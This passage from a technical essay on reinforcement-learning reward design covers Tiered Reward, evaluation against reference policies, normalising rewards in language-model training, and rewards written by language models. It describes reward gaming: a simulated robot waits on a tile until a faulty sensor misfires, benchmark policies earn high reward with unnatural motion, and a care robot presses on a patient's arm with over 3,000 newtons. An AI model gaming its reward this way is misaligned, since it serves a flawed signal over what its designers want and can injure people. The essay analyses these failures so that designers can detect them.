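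Runs that reach a time limit still count, but they contain no data on later steps. At γ = 0.9, the steps after step 100 can change X_g or X_o by at most 0.00002. At γ = 0.99, they can change either by up to 0.36, so a 100-step test would be far too short.

The designer also has to decide which variation to measure. In the spacecraft study, Muslimani and colleagues evaluated each reward on 125 landings, using five training runs, five saved versions of the policy from each run, and five landings per version. This is suitable for judging the reward because it includes variation between training runs, but the 125 landings aren't independent. A designer about to deploy one policy should instead collect all the evaluation runs from that policy.

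Good reference policies include standing still, the safest hand-written route and the previous version of the agent. Data can show that a reference is clearly better than the trained policy at some step, but not that it is at least as good at every step, because a tie looks the same as a very small loss. A practical check is to raise an alarm when a reference is clearly better at some step and not clearly worse at any.

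When the designer prefers a reference policy to the trained one, comparing their returns helps locate the fault. If the reference has a higher return, the learning algorithm has failed to find the best policy. If it has a lower return, the reward favours the wrong behaviour, and more training would not help. Knox and colleagues complain that most of the driving papers they examined didn't report returns, so readers can't tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from the reward. If the reference truly dominates the trained policy, a correct Tiered Reward always gives it the higher return, so a lower return means that the code, the labels or the estimates are wrong.

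Tests of behaviour are most useful when the reward doesn't include them. In a study where 14 robotics experts designed driving rewards, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) counts violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. It keeps these counts out of the reward so that they remain an independent measure.

### How much a dominating policy can gain

The formula for V implies that if the trained policy's return is within ε of the highest possible return V*, a policy that dominates it can increase X_g by at most ε/a and reduce X_o by at most ε/b. It can't reach both limits at once, because a times the increase plus b times the reduction can't exceed ε.

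The bound is much weaker for late events. Suppose the trained policy falls with probability d at step t, and the other policy avoids that fall but is otherwise identical. The difference in X_o is then dγ^t, so d can be as large as ε/(bγ^t). With b = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the avoidable risk is at most 1.4% at step 3, but it can be 24% at step 30. By step 44, a policy can fall every time and still be within 0.01 of the optimum, because a fall at that step lowers the return by only 0.0097. The curve O(t) shows these late falls clearly if the test runs are long enough.

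To use the bound, the designer needs a value for ε, which the training program can't measure directly because V* is unknown. The designer can use the map to find an upper limit on ε. If no policy can reach a goal in fewer than m steps, then V* is at most W + aγ^m, the return from reaching a goal with certainty at step m. For the robot with rewards of −1, 0 and +1, m is 3, so V* is at most 0.729. Short returns 0.583, so its ε is at most 0.146. Short is optimal, so its true ε is zero. If a reference policy has a higher return than the trained policy, the difference between their returns is a lower limit on ε. If the upper and lower limits are far apart, the designer knows little about ε and has to rely on the curves.

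### Wrong labels and misleading sensors

All the calculations so far assume the tier labels are correct. If a program labels the wrong place as the bay, or nobody has listed a wet patch as an obstacle, the inequalities still hold, the scripted runs still pass and the curves still look excellent, because these checks cover arrivals at the labelled states rather than at the places that matter.

A real robot usually recognises its goal through a sensor, and the sensor may be wrong more often in some places than in others. Suppose the bay's sensor also reacts to a reflection on one floor tile, which the robot can reach at step 1. While the robot stands there, the sensor misfires with probability f at each step, and the software then gives +1 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, standing on the tile returns

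0.9f/(0.1 + 0.9f).

If f is 0.2, this comes to 0.643, compared with 0.583 for Short, the best real route when a and b are both 1. The robot therefore stands on the tile and waits for the sensor to misfire. This policy never reaches the bay, so Long dominates it.

The robot prefers the tile whenever f is above about 16%. A stronger penalty for falling makes the tile's false success more attractive, because the real routes become less rewarding and the tile carries no risk. If the designer raises the penalty until the robot would take Long, the threshold drops to about 13%.

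This fault is hard to find by testing the sensor in ordinary conditions. On a floor with 1,000 tiles, a 20% error on one tile adds only 0.02 percentage points to the average error. But an agent that maximises reward spends its time where the reward is easiest to get. The designer should compare the sensor's readings with an independent record, such as a person's checks of the bay, during runs of the trained policy.

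Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve, or even harm, the real objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* examines in theory when a simplified or approximate reward is safe to optimise. It concludes that such a reward has to meet demanding standards, which natural ways of simplifying the true reward often fail to meet. Knox and colleagues object to the term "reward hacking" because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

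The environment can also change after training. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target near two pillars that it couldn't see. The arm could learn the pillars' rough positions but not their thickness. With a penalty only for collisions, it learned to pass within 9.6 millimetres of the pillars, because a wider path takes longer. When the pillars' radius grew from 30 to 55 millimetres, the arm reached the target without a collision in fewer than 10% of runs.

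The guarantee for Tiered Reward wouldn't have helped here, even if the task had met its conditions, because an environment-independent reward remains suitable when the pillars grow, but the old policy may no longer be optimal for it. Hao added a penalty for coming within 80 millimetres of a pillar. The arm then kept 47.9 millimetres away and succeeded in more than 88% of runs at every pillar size, but its path was about 19% longer. When the collision penalty was instead made 25 to 50 times larger, the arm learned to keep a margin in only one or two training runs out of ten.

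A penalty for being near an obstacle breaks the condition that all background states give the same reward. To keep the three-tier guarantee, a designer can instead label a ring around each pillar as part of the obstacle and end the run when the arm enters it.

### Rewards for language models and by language models

Developers often train language models on a sum of several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for the requested format. In a common method, they sample a group of answers to the same prompt, subtract the group's average total from each answer's total, and divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's totals.

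Subtracting the average from the total for a whole answer is harmless because it doesn't change which answer in the group scores higher. Adding a constant at every step, as in the robot's upright bonus, can change the ranking because a longer run receives it more times. Dividing can lose information. If one answer earns 0 and another earns 1, the scaled totals are −1 and +1. If the second answer instead earns 2 by meeting both criteria, the scaled totals are still −1 and +1, so meeting both criteria gives no stronger signal than meeting one.

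The developer can divide each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding them, but this is worse for a carefully chosen penalty. Suppose a share p of the group's answers are harmful and get −b, while the rest get 0. The standard deviation is b√(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it cancels b, and a penalty of 1,000 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

Applying the weights after scaling restores some control. A weight of w then acts like a penalty of w/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2w when half the answers are harmful and about 10w when one in a hundred is. The effective trade-off therefore changes as the model improves, and may differ between prompts. Because the weights stay positive, an answer that is better on every criterion still receives a higher training signal than one that is worse, but the developer no longer sets the trade-off. The developer should check it by calculating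 the ratio from the scaled rewards, as with the robot's scripted runs.

Language models also write rewards for other agents, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on the results. Many of the systems it compares choose between rewards by how well the policy trained on each one scores on the benchmark's own reward, a proxy for what people want.

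Two of the researchers watched recordings and judged whether each policy had done its task and whether its behaviour looked natural. On simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the two researchers judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training was at fault, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained ones. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's reward, and scoring a few hand-written behaviours before training would have revealed it.

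In a more worrying case, one policy for a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward for human preferences.

Watching videos is an unreliable way to catch such faults, because force and speed are hard to see on film. The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score for simple arm movements, but only 0.36 for the care tasks and 0.26 for the humanoid ones. A vision model used as the judge even scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers discovered only by watching the clips. With only two raters, both of them authors, the study can't establish how common these failures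 are, but the force of 3,000 newtons on a patient's arm doesn't depend on the raters' judgement. The robot's designer has to measure force directly and label anything above a safe limit as an obstacle.
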